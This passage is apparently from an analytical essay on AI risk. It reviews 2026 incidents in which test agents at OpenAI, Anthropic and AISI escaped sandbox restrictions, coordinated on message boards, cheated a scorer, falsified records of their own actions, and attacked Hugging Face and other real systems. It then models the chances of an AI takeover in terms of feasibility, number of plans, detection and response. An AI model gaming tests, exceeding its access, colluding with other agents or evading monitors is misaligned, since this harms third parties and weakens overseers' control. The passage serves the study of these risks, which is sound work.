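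OpenAI began the tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual cybersecurity filters.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent posted the first message on what became the agents' main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

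The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had tasks they couldn't complete. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by an agent that expected to find the test's reference solutions on Hugging Face. METR agrees that the agents were cheating but thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution. METR had better evidence about motive, since it could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what they did on its servers.

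### Cooperation and a shared mistake

Karnofsky assumed that large numbers of AIs would work together, which critics such as Kraus doubt, but in this case hundreds did. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the start of the attack, more than 90% soon joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments while it was active. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

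The cooperation is limited evidence because nearly all the agents were copies of one model, with the same kind of task and the same reason to cheat. OpenAI had also trained the model to work with other agents in some situations, which may explain much of what happened. The incident makes it more plausible that copies of a single system would cooperate without anyone telling them to, but it provides little evidence about whether systems from rival companies with different goals would.

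The agents worked in parallel on three broad ways to make the scorer accept a false result. METR thinks they reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. But they duplicated work and got into conflicts, and by 13 July none of the three approaches had given them a general way to fool the scorer.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out the answers that the scorer would accept. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they didn't submit them. OpenAI's version made no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist, and attacked another company while looking for clues about it. The agents had plenty of labour and several approaches, but every approach relied on the same false belief, and this kind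 of common error limits the value of extra plans.

Parallel efforts can also help each other. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's systems, and used it to regain administrator access. Most of the earlier agents had stopped a week before.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they got into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. The company didn't yet know which model the agents ran on.

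OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems led it to investigate its agents. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken some of them. OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

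The unsanctioned contact between agents was much older. An agent posted the first known message on 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI made the connection. People at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble on four occasions:

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The activity continued |
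| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents taking ExploitGym and using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An administrator-level break-in to the service that hosted the messages | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on internal systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |

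According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier signs. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

These were mostly failures to respond well after discovery. On 27 June responders knew about both the message board and the agents' attempt to get around network restrictions, but they let the test continue. OpenAI acted on 5 July, but the incident-response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the contact between agents. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again within 48 hours. An observer who looked only at d, the chance of discovery in the exposure models, would have been too optimistic about OpenAI's defences.

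OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had already received two alerts without ending the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if staff didn't respond to an alert in time, which would address this problem more directly.

### How long discovery took elsewhere

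OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest in April. It had identified all three by 24 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

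Anthropic had told these agents that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. The agents didn't break out of a sealed environment or work together. In the most widespread case, software that one model published ran on 15 real computers before the hosting site removed it about an hour later.

AISI found its incident much sooner. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a cybersecurity test. The technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes dates the unsanctioned activity to 25–28 July, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6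 Sol took the other two. AISI said the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knew of no real-world harm.

| Incident | Began | Who discovered it, and when | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About 2 days |
| OpenAI's part in that attack | 11 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days |
| Claude's access to real systems | April | Anthropic, by 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest incident |
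| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | 25 July | AISI, on 28 July | 3 days |

The comparison gives some support to the claim that larger efforts are easier to notice. OpenAI discovered the early July break-in because the agents had overloaded the service they were using. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Anthropic's six runs were scattered among 141,006 and went unnoticed for months. But AISI took only three days to find a problem in ten runs, so the quality of monitoring may matter at least as much as the number of agents.

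The discoveries also depended on one another. OpenAI's agents had left traces at Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI recognise them. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's search. The simplest exposure models treat each plan's discovery as independent, but here one discovery made others more likely, even at a different company.

The frequency of incidents is harder to compare. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. Much of this difference must come from how they counted. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, out of all the runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI also counted failed attempts, and the agents it studied had open access. Neither figure is the general chance that an agent will misbehave.

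### Stopping the agents

OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the problem. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it had recorded all work with that family of research models as shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model in the attack and of models derived from it. It later found another version from the same family still running and shut that down on 29 July, so it took OpenAI nine days to stop every copy it knew of on computers it controlled.

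Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. The tests and most of this training had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the meantime, the company added a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

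Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the activity, and Out-Law adds that AISI ended the tests it was running. The incident is less encouraging about whether organisations learn from each other's mistakes, since the activity began four days after OpenAI's disclosure.

Exposure led to a response in every case, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the response included halting some training. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies would ignore any warning. But Anthropic's pauses lasted only weeks and covered only particular kinds of work. Stopping agents on a company's own computers is also the easiest kind of response, and it wouldn't have stopped a copy running somewhere else.

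It is also unclear how much the response did to end the attack on Hugging Face. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then or soon after. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process ended them. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, so nobody can say how far they would otherwise have got.

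### Motive and concealment

The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing score, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal in its six runs. Neither investigation found an AI seeking lasting control. METR didn't examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

The incidents still bear on Thorstad's objection that an agent's other values may stop it from doing something useful. METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group. In Anthropic's first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 realised in all four runs that the target was real and carried on. A newer test model stopped by itself when it reached the same conclusion. These systems can show the restraint Thorstad describes, but they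 don't do so reliably.

Anthropic has some evidence that flawed training is one cause. It deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that were open to cheating, and in simulations that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. If flawed training is an important cause, developers can reduce the problem by fixing the training tasks, but it would also mean that dangerous behaviour can arise without anyone intending it and without the AI wanting power for its own sake.

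The agents also made less effort to hide from people than an AI attempting a takeover would. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All of these were small and obvious tests, and the reasoning METR read was about fooling the automated scorer. The agents seemed unconcerned that someone might read their reasoning, so METR could use it to find out what they wanted. An AI hiding a plan from people might take much longer to discover, though people who expected such a plan might also watch more closely than OpenAI did in June.

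METR had access to the agents' reasoning but couldn't read everything, so it relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. The copies made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR noticed no lies in the copies' analysis but couldn't rule them out. Any proposal to have AI systems watch each other faces the same practical difficulty, because when hundreds of agents act at once, people may have to trust a monitor they can't fully check.

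### Cases nobody has found

On 20 July, the attack on Hugging Face was the only one of these incidents publicly known. At least three others had already happened at Anthropic. Those became known because Anthropic looked for them, and the organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed them. Similar incidents may have happened at companies that haven't searched their records, or that have searched and published nothing.

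The missing cases make discovery look faster than it is, because an incident that takes years to find can't appear in a list compiled a few months after it began. Suppose that 40 incidents begin on the same day, and that people find half of them after 5 days and the other half after 400. Six months later, anyone who averages the known cases will conclude that discovery takes 5 days, when the true average is more than 200.

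Known incidents can also make large efforts look more common than they are. If there were 10 large incidents and 100 small ones, and people found 90% of the large ones but only 5% of the small ones, the known cases would be nine large incidents and five small ones. Most known incidents would be large, even though fewer than one in ten of all incidents were.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two independent searches. If the first finds 10 cases, the second finds 8, and 4 cases appear in both, the total is probably about 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. This method doesn't work for the 2026 incidents because the searches weren't independent. They covered different companies' systems, and one prompted another.

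The record of responses is probably biased too, because a company that finds a problem and carries on testing has more reason to keep quiet than one that stops. The fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all took action is therefore weak evidence about what a less open organisation would do. And if an AI hid its preparations well enough, no list of incidents would include them. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

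## Estimating the chance with feasibility, dependence and detection together

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all relied on the same false belief, and they left traces that people could find. An AI attempting a takeover might have both problems, so an estimate of its chances has to account for both the requirements its plans share and the risk of detection.

If an AI prepares n plans together, it takes over only if the requirement common to all of them holds, no exposure brings a response in time, and at least one plan works. The chance of that is

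P = s × (1 − dr)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

As before, s is the chance that the shared requirement holds, and q is the chance that one plan works if it does. We also use d for the chance of exposure and r for the chance of an effective response.

If s already includes the chance that the AI can work in secret, counting the risk of discovery again for each plan makes the total too low. In the examples below, s is therefore only the chance that takeover is feasible for this AI at all.

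### Two worked cases

Two people might agree that each plan has a 50% chance of working if takeover is feasible, and that humans have a 20% chance of discovering any given plan. The cautious one, who is reluctant to predict takeover, thinks takeover has a 10% chance of being feasible and that humans would respond effectively to every plan they discovered. The pessimistic one thinks takeover has a 90% chance of being feasible and that humans would respond effectively to 25% of the plans they discovered. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

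| Number of plans | Cautious (s = 0.1, r = 1) | Pessimistic (s = 0.9, r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 43% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 61% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 69% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 54% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 32% |

The AI's chance of success is highest with two plans in the cautious case, at 4.8%, and with four in the pessimistic case. Preparing more plans than that lowers its chance in both cases, but in the pessimistic case the chance wouldn't fall below 4.8% until the AI prepared 58 plans at once.

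The gap is about as large if the AI tries its plans one at a time and humans can discover only the ones that fail. With an unlimited supply of plans, the AI's chance of success is then about 8% in the cautious case and 86% in the pessimistic one.

### Changing one input at a time

Since the two people disagree about only two inputs, it is easy to see how much each one contributes:

| | s | r | Best number of plans | Chance of takeover |
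|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 100% | 2 | 4.8% |
| Raise only s | 90% | 100% | 2 | 43% |
| Lower only r | 10% | 25% | 4 | 7.6% |
| Pessimistic | 90% | 25% | 4 | 69% |

Most of the gap comes from s. The comparison slightly understates the effect of r, because r changes by a factor of four while s changes by a factor of nine, but a larger change in r wouldn't close much more of the gap. Even if humans never responded to anything, the cautious total couldn't exceed 10%.

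The number of plans matters even less. Going from one plan to the number that gives the AI its best chance raises that chance from 4.0% to 4.8% in the cautious case and from 43% to 69% in the pessimistic one. Two people who argued only about how many plans an AI could think of would therefore leave most of their disagreement unresolved, and would do better to discuss whether takeover is feasible at all.

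This result depends on each plan having a fairly good chance of working. If each had only a 5% chance and the other pessimistic inputs stayed the same, one plan would give the AI a 4% chance of takeover and 13 plans would give it 22%. So a long list of plans can make a large difference when the plans are weak, takeover is probably feasible and people seldom respond to what they discover. With the cautious inputs, one such weak plan would give the AI a 0.4% chance of takeover and four would give it 0.8%.

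### Whether the AI would try

These figures assume that the AI attempts a takeover. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly separates an AI's capabilities from its propensities, meaning how often and why it would use those capabilities against its developers' wishes. If there were a 10% chance that a system would make an attempt, the pessimistic 69% would become about 7%. Including that chance in s instead would lower s from 90% to 9% and give the same answer, but doing both would count it twice.

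Motive also depends on the other inputs. The AI in the earlier example, which needed a chance of success above 20%, would attempt a takeover if it shared the pessimistic estimate but not if it shared the cautious one.

However, the AI might know more than the person making the estimate. The cautious estimate could be 10% only because that person doesn't know a settled fact, such as whether any AI of this ability could defeat human institutions. An AI that knew takeover was feasible would put its own chance at 48% and go ahead. We therefore can't safely assume that an AI would be deterred just because humans think its chances are poor.

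### When several inputs change together

A pessimist can object that changing one input at a time is misleading, because a more capable AI would change most of them at once. It might meet requirements that weaker systems couldn't, make better plans and hide them more skilfully. This is the pessimist's best reply, since it doesn't depend on how many plans anyone can list.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make the same point about risk models in general. They write that capabilities "tend to move in tandem", so an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Yet most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent. A risk model with five inputs, such as the one here, has ten pairs of inputs that might be related.

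Suppose that, starting from the cautious case, greater capability raises s from 10% to 30%, raises q from 50% to 70% and lowers d from 20% to 10%. Separately, these changes would raise the chance of takeover from 4.8% to 14%, 5.8% and 6.4% respectively. Together, they would raise it to 22%.

The relationship between the inputs also matters to someone who can't decide between the two cases. If each case is equally likely to be right, the chance of takeover is the average of 4.8% and 69%, or about 37%. Averaging the inputs first, with 50% for s and 62.5% for r, gives only 29%, because it ignores that high feasibility and poor responses occur together in the pessimistic case.

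Some evidence suggests that capability affects d. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies weaker AIs supervising stronger ones in four games, using Elo ratings like those in chess. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about deception), 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further against even stronger systems. The large gap between debate and the other games suggests that success depends heavily on how people arrange the oversight. None of the games resembles months of preparation in the real world.

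The formula doesn't show how quickly the inputs will change as AI becomes more capable. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) gives an example of this kind of limitation. Bob thinks Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will move during the flight. A model with a stationary Moon can't test his argument, however accurate it is otherwise. Similarly, a calculation with fixed inputs can't test the claim that the inputs will get worse as AI improves. Testing this requires a separate estimate for each level of capability.

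Better defences can also move several inputs at once in the other direction. Companies could protect model weights more securely, keep people in charge of weapons and factories, monitor agents continuously and practise shutting them down. Suppose that, starting from the pessimistic case, these measures lower s to 60% and q to 30%, and raise d to 40% and r to 75%. The AI's best chance then falls from 69% to 15%.

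Defenders can use more capable AI too. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the July attack. It also suggests that this made Hugging Face an unusual target, and that similar intrusions could do more damage at organisations with weaker defences. Progress in AI may therefore raise d at well-prepared organisations while lowering it elsewhere, and an attacker can often choose which to target.

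### Routes nobody has listed

The worked cases also assume that people know what the plans would need. Defenders of the argument from many plans often point out that an AI might find a plan nobody has imagined. Kovarik and colleagues examine an argument that an AI could get past any restrictions by acting through people, building copies or tools, disabling the restrictions, or "taking actions that we did not foresee".

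Philosophers of science call this last kind of option a catch-all, a hypothesis that covers everything not on the list. It causes trouble because how strongly evidence supports a theory depends partly on how likely the evidence would be if the theory were false, and the truth might be a theory that nobody has thought of. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called the question of how likely the evidence would be under the catch-all "utterly intractable" because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science. Salmon proposed comparing only the known theories with one another. Someone who followed his advice here could say that cyberattack is a more promising route than persuasion but couldn't estimate the chance of takeover.

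Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have considered all the likely ones. Kyle Stanford argues from history that they have repeatedly failed to do this, as Konstantinou's *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”* (2022) explains. A critic who rejects every known takeover route and concludes that takeover is impossible reasons the same way.

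Stanford's conclusion mainly concerns fundamental theories about remote parts of nature. He accepts that ruling out alternatives usually works in everyday life, as *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* points out. It is hard to say which of these cases AI takeover resembles more. The routes to takeover involve familiar things such as computers, money and governments, so they are easier to list well, but the people listing them might be much less capable than the AI that would choose among them.

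*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues from Stanford's view that if there is probably an unknown theory at least as plausible as the best known one, nobody should give the best known theory a probability above about one half. In the case of takeover, this could be a reason to doubt that an AI would use any particular route on the list, but it gives no reason to think that takeover itself is likely.

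Some philosophers conclude that a catch-all should have no probability at all. De Canson disagrees in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that we can know something useful about a possibility without knowing its content. She imagines someone who receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poetry. A track record can also help. For example, a physicist who knows how many past theories failed might expect today's to fail too.

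*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) takes this approach to a proposed theory of particle physics. It gives unknown explanations "a modest probability" based on past experience, and its optimist and pessimist disagree about how probable such explanations are.

No AI takeover attempts are on record, but agents have surprised their developers in a few recorded cases. OpenAI's agents set up message boards, which supports giving some probability to unlisted plans. However, the agents failed to fool the scorer, which shows that plans can also run into unexpected difficulties.

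Unknown obstacles deserve some probability for much the same reasons as unknown plans. Rowbottom extends Stanford's argument from theories to models, methods, instruments and experiments that nobody has conceived. He points out that for more than a century after Newton, people didn't know how much classical mechanics could predict, because nobody had developed the necessary models. A takeover plan might look sound only because nobody has worked out the details that would reveal its flaw. Someone might also invent a new way to detect hidden aims.

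An unlisted plan can take the total above s only if it doesn't need the shared requirement. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an unlisted plan succeeds when that requirement isn't met. This adds 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5 percentage points, to the cautious estimate, but only 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5 points, to the pessimistic one.

Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that some unknown obstacle would stop every plan, listed or not:

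| | Cautious | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Listed plans and obstacles only | 4.8% | 69% |
| With unlisted plans | 9.3% | 69% |
| With unlisted plans and unlisted obstacles | 6.5% | 48% |

Accounting for both unknown plans and unknown obstacles brings the two estimates closer together. The cautious person has more to learn from unknown plans but is likely to remember unknown obstacles more easily. The reverse is true of the pessimistic person.

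### Whether the inputs can be tested

Kovarik and colleagues raise the possibility that human extinction caused by AI is "invisible" to existing scientific methods. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, and they ask what a model would need to test a typical argument for that hypothesis.

Such a model would have to include human concepts that are hard to define, such as happiness and harm. The AI would have to be able to take apart nearly anything in the model's world, and that world would have to contain people who could die out. The model would also need at least one way for the AI to get around restrictions, such as people it could influence or effects its designers didn't know about. Each condition makes the model more complicated. To prove anything with it, experts would also have to find strategies for the AI and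 show that they were close to the best possible. The real world meets all the conditions except this last one.

Experiments have a different problem, because a realistic one might require building the dangerous AI. But Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether their hypothesis is true, and they discuss an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal. They also suggest that researchers might learn more by splitting the question into smaller parts. The formula's inputs are one way to split it, and researchers can test some of them without testing takeover as a whole.

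Jackson and colleagues describe how such partial tests could work. Researchers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. They can instead compare one component of a risk model with an experimental result before using that result to update the model. The biology trial described earlier shows why this is worthwhile, since far fewer participants finished than the researchers had expected.

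These observations would change the inputs:

| Input | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| s, the shared requirement holds | An AI keeps running on outside computers despite a determined effort to remove it, or robots maintain a data centre without people | Skilled teams using the best models repeatedly fail to defeat a safeguard that every known plan would have to get past |
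| q, a plan works if the requirement holds | Agents complete long attacks on realistic networks with active defenders | Agents that do well in simulations keep failing at physical work or against people who respond |
| n, the number of workable plans | An AI produces many plans that experts judge sound and that have different weaknesses | Plans that look different keep failing for the same reason |
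| d, humans discover a plan | Monitors catch most hidden plots that independent testers give to more capable models | Old records turn out to contain serious incidents that nobody noticed |
| r, a discovery brings an effective response | Companies and governments quickly stop agents in surprise drills, including copies on computers they don't control | Staff see a clear warning and let the activity continue |

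The AI's chance rises with s and q and falls with d and r. Drills would give only a rough estimate of r. If responders succeeded in all 20 drills, r could still be as low as 86% at the usual 95% confidence level, and real incidents might be harder than the drills.

There has been little preparation for the kind of response that r represents. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that very little work addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* likewise says that these risks "remain unaddressed". Until somebody practises such responses, there is little support for the cautious case's r of 100%.

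Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven warning signs. Scheming and attempts to avoid shutdown are mostly evidence about motive, while deception also affects d, and obtaining resources without permission affects q. Their warning scale runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (controls have failed and corrective measures don't work). Their institute rated the summer 2026 incidents Level 2.

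The Level 2 rating depends on how one reads the scale. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The institute found three warning signs in AISI's most serious case. Level 2 may be correct if all four conditions are required, but the case belongs at Level 4 if any one is enough. A warning scale needs a rule for whether a level requires all of its conditions or only one.

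Some researchers doubt that this kind of calculation can work at all. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports the view that ordinary probabilistic methods don't suit complex systems that include AI. Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful but warn that a detailed model built on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. They suggest using several simple models and checking whether the same measures help most in each, even if the totals differ. The formula can still show whether two people disagree about feasibility, plans or responses, even when neither trusts the final percentage.

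### A procedure for making or judging an argument

1. Say whether the argument claims many disasters, many requirements or many plans. Only the last supports using the formula here. Say also whether the estimate is for takeover or extinction, and whether it assumes that an AI makes an attempt.

2. Group the plans by what they need. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends tracing causes both forwards from an AI's abilities and backwards from the harm. Working backwards from takeover is a good way to find requirements that plans share even when they begin differently. Treat plans that would fail for the same reason as one group, and leave some probability for unlisted plans and unlisted obstacles.

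3. Estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If an AI has already deceived its developers for a year, it is probably better at deception than it seemed at the start, and its monitors are probably worse. Check whether one underlying fact, such as a large jump in capability, would change several estimates together.

4. Charge every plan for its exposure. Ask who might notice it, whether they would understand what they saw, and whether they could stop the other plans in time. Compare the total with the chance from the best single plan, because the AI may do better by trying fewer.

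5. Write down the assumption that matters most and an observation that would change it. Jackson and colleagues recommend revising estimates when important evidence arrives, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, instead of waiting for a scheduled review.
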